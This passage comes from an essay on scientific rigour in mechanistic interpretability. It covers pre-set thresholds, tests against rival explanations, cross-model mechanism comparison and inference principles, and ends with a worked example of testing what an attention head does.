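| The model's output probabilities | Difference below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Yes |
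| The model's weights | Largest error below 0.001 | 0 | No |
| Effects of changing single components | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 | No |
| Effects of removing single components | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 | No |

McCann reported the first result as a near miss instead of relaxing the threshold, and acknowledged that the other three results were trivial. The "explanation" was the trained model itself with labels on its parts, so the weights had to match. The method for predicting the components' effects was mathematically equivalent to measuring them.

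The original, more demanding plan called for an algorithm written independently of the trained weights and a different method of predicting effects. That method failed badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five networks, and McCann replaced it with one that couldn't fail. Researchers therefore need to fix the explanation and the prediction method in advance, as well as the threshold.

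The thresholds were more useful when McCann applied the explanation to four other networks of the same design, whose inner layers had trained separately. The predicted and measured effects now correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69. To explain this, McCann proposed that the networks do the same computation in rotated coordinates. An autoencoder trained on one network was worse than useless on another, but a single rotation of the activations made it work almost as well as on its own network. Rotation also worked fairly well on nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70M. McCann rejected a further hypothesis, that a more thorough search for the right rotation would make the weights match too, because the largest error was still about 280 times the threshold.

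One result fits the rotation hypothesis poorly. In the Pythia models, features from different autoencoders pointed in closely matching directions (an average cosine similarity above 0.9) before any rotation. If the coordinates differ by a random rotation, these directions should be nearly unrelated. The autoencoders may have started from the same random directions and stayed close to them, much like the soft-frozen autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues. Training them from different starting directions would test this.

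### Testing against rivals

A threshold can rule out a bad explanation, but it doesn't help us choose between two that predict the same results. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that many researchers find a component that affects behaviour and call it a mechanism without saying what it does. Their example is research on how language models recall facts. Researchers had located layers that carry factual information, but changing those layers wasn't necessarily an effective way to edit a fact. Damaging the layers should harm recall whether the fact is stored there or passes through.

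The framework asks researchers to describe what a network computes, the steps it takes, and which parts carry out each step. They can then test the explanation severely, which means choosing a test it would probably fail if a rival were true. Gong's study of N-back did this by finding cases where the precision and interference accounts made different predictions. Such a test rules out only the rivals that researchers have thought of.

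Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, focus on what an intervention should do. They complain that changing a supposed feature often affects several behaviours at once, or has different effects on similar inputs. Repairing a model requires a stable component, a predictable effect and a clear criterion for success. These requirements rule out features that merely tend to accompany a behaviour.

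One example is a translation model whose training examples contain only male doctors. A neuron makes the model choose masculine words in Spanish, and it might respond either to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the model is judging gender by profession, but if it responds to men, the model may be translating correctly. Every training example fits both explanations. A researcher could separate them by testing the model on sentences about female doctors and male nurses. Until then, removing the neuron might fix a bias or break a correct translation.

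Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work in the same way without first saying what that way is. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task. If the models work differently, a variant's activations should resemble those of its own family more than those of the other model. If they work in the same way, which one is closer should be a matter of chance. The score is

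congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s is how often the model's own family is closer. If this happens in 18 of 20 comparisons, the score is 1 − |18/10 − 1| = 0.2. If it happens in 11, the score is 0.9.

Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-built ways to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted. The sorting methods scored an average of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting methods. On the task with names, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 across families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

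The test can provide evidence against the claim that an explanation of a small model also applies to a larger one. But for the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits to decide which parts didn't matter. If those circuits are as unstable as the ones in the variance study, some variants may work differently from the original. The method also compares activations linearly, so it relies on the same assumption as linear mappings.

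### Steps that researchers skip

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, offer five principles, each of which blocks a common jump to a conclusion. A researcher should:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish having an effect from having a particular role.
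4. Find out how the parts depend on one another, beyond what each does alone.
5. Check what stays the same across conditions and networks, and reconsider the first choice if necessary.

They add that every one of these inferences depends on how the researcher took the measurements.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the third principle with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a finch from singing properly, but a finch with permanent damage to the same region recovers. The sudden change seems to disrupt other regions that the song depends on. Similarly, later components in a language model can partly make up for an attention head that researchers have switched off. Researchers therefore can't tell what a part contributes to a behavior just from how much the behavior changes when they switch the part off.

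The fifth principle may make the results on unstable circuits less damaging. Two circuits with few connections in common could still run the same algorithm, and Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant while the components changed. But if a researcher moves to a more abstract description whenever a detailed one fails, that is the kind of rescue Popper criticised. The new description has to predict something too. Researchers can use the principles to identify what kind of evidence is missing, but not to decide how much of it is enough.

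### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, and can predict a planet's position with either. Méloux and colleagues, in the study of XOR, accept that one could judge explanations of networks pragmatically too, by whether they help people predict or control behaviour. They cite a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that swapping activations can switch on dormant pathways that a network doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that their method still predicted and controlled the model's behaviour, which can be true even if Makelov and colleagues are right about the pathways.

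The pragmatic reply works for claims about what will happen under stated conditions. If a probe's score reliably predicts that a model will refuse a request, the prediction is useful even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. Repairs can also work without a unique explanation. Lee and colleagues describe a system that assesses knee X-rays using concepts chosen by medical experts. Its results improved when experts corrected those concepts, whether or not another description of the system would have worked as well.

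Passing these tests doesn't show that a network works in only one way. In the invented XOR network, switching off a and b to remove the behaviour would change nothing. An auditor has the same problem, because finding a harmless mechanism that reproduces the model's answers doesn't show that there is no harmful one. Finding a harmful mechanism and showing that its removal stops the harm is still useful, even if the description of the mechanism is imperfect.

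A repair that passes its tests can still fail under new conditions. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used conversations to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to carry over to ordinary web text. A pragmatic claim therefore has to specify the inputs it covers, and success on those inputs doesn't support a broader claim about what the feature represents.

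### Rewriting "this head detects names"

Suppose a researcher sees that, at the final word of the sentence about Anna and Tom, one attention head gives most of its weight to the names. The researcher concludes that "this head detects names". The same observation would also fit a head that attends to capital letters, or to words near the start of the text. And "detects" could mean that the head responds to names, that it passes them on, or that the model depends on it to do so.

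A better, more specific claim would be that, at the end of sentences like this one, the head finds people's names and copies them forward, and the model uses them to choose its answer. The rival explanations then predict different results.

| Change to the text | Finds people's names | Finds capital letters | Finds early words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the names in lower case | Stays on the names | Leaves the names | Stays on the names |
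| Replace the names with "Monday" and "Paris" | Leaves those words | Stays on those words | Stays on those words |
| Add a long sentence without names at the start | Follows the names | Follows the names | Moves to the new sentence |

The first test relies on the auxiliary assumption that the model still recognises "anna" as a name. The researcher can check this by seeing whether the model still completes the sentence correctly.

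These tests show only what the head attends to. To test whether the model uses the names, the researcher can replace the head's output with its output from a sentence about Maria and David. If the claim is right, the model should become more likely to answer with one of the new names. Replacing the output of other heads in the same layer should have a much smaller effect, and replacing this head's output shouldn't affect unrelated choices, such as "is" or "are".

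With thresholds, the claim might read:

> On 500 new sentences of this kind, the head will give at least 70 per cent of its weight to people's names, in capitals or lower case, and less than 20 per cent to other capitalised words in the same positions. Replacing its output will change the answer to one of the new names in at least half of the sentences. Replacing the outputs of ten random heads from its layer, one at a time, will do so in fewer than 5 per cent. Replacing the original head's output will change the choice between "is" and "are" in fewer than 2 per cent of a separate set of sentences.

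The numbers are illustrative, but the researcher must choose them before looking at the new sentences. If replacing the output has no effect, other heads may be compensating. The researcher must also test that explanation, for example by preventing those heads from responding to the change and replacing the output again. If the head passes everything except the lower-case test, the researcher should claim only that it finds capitalised names.
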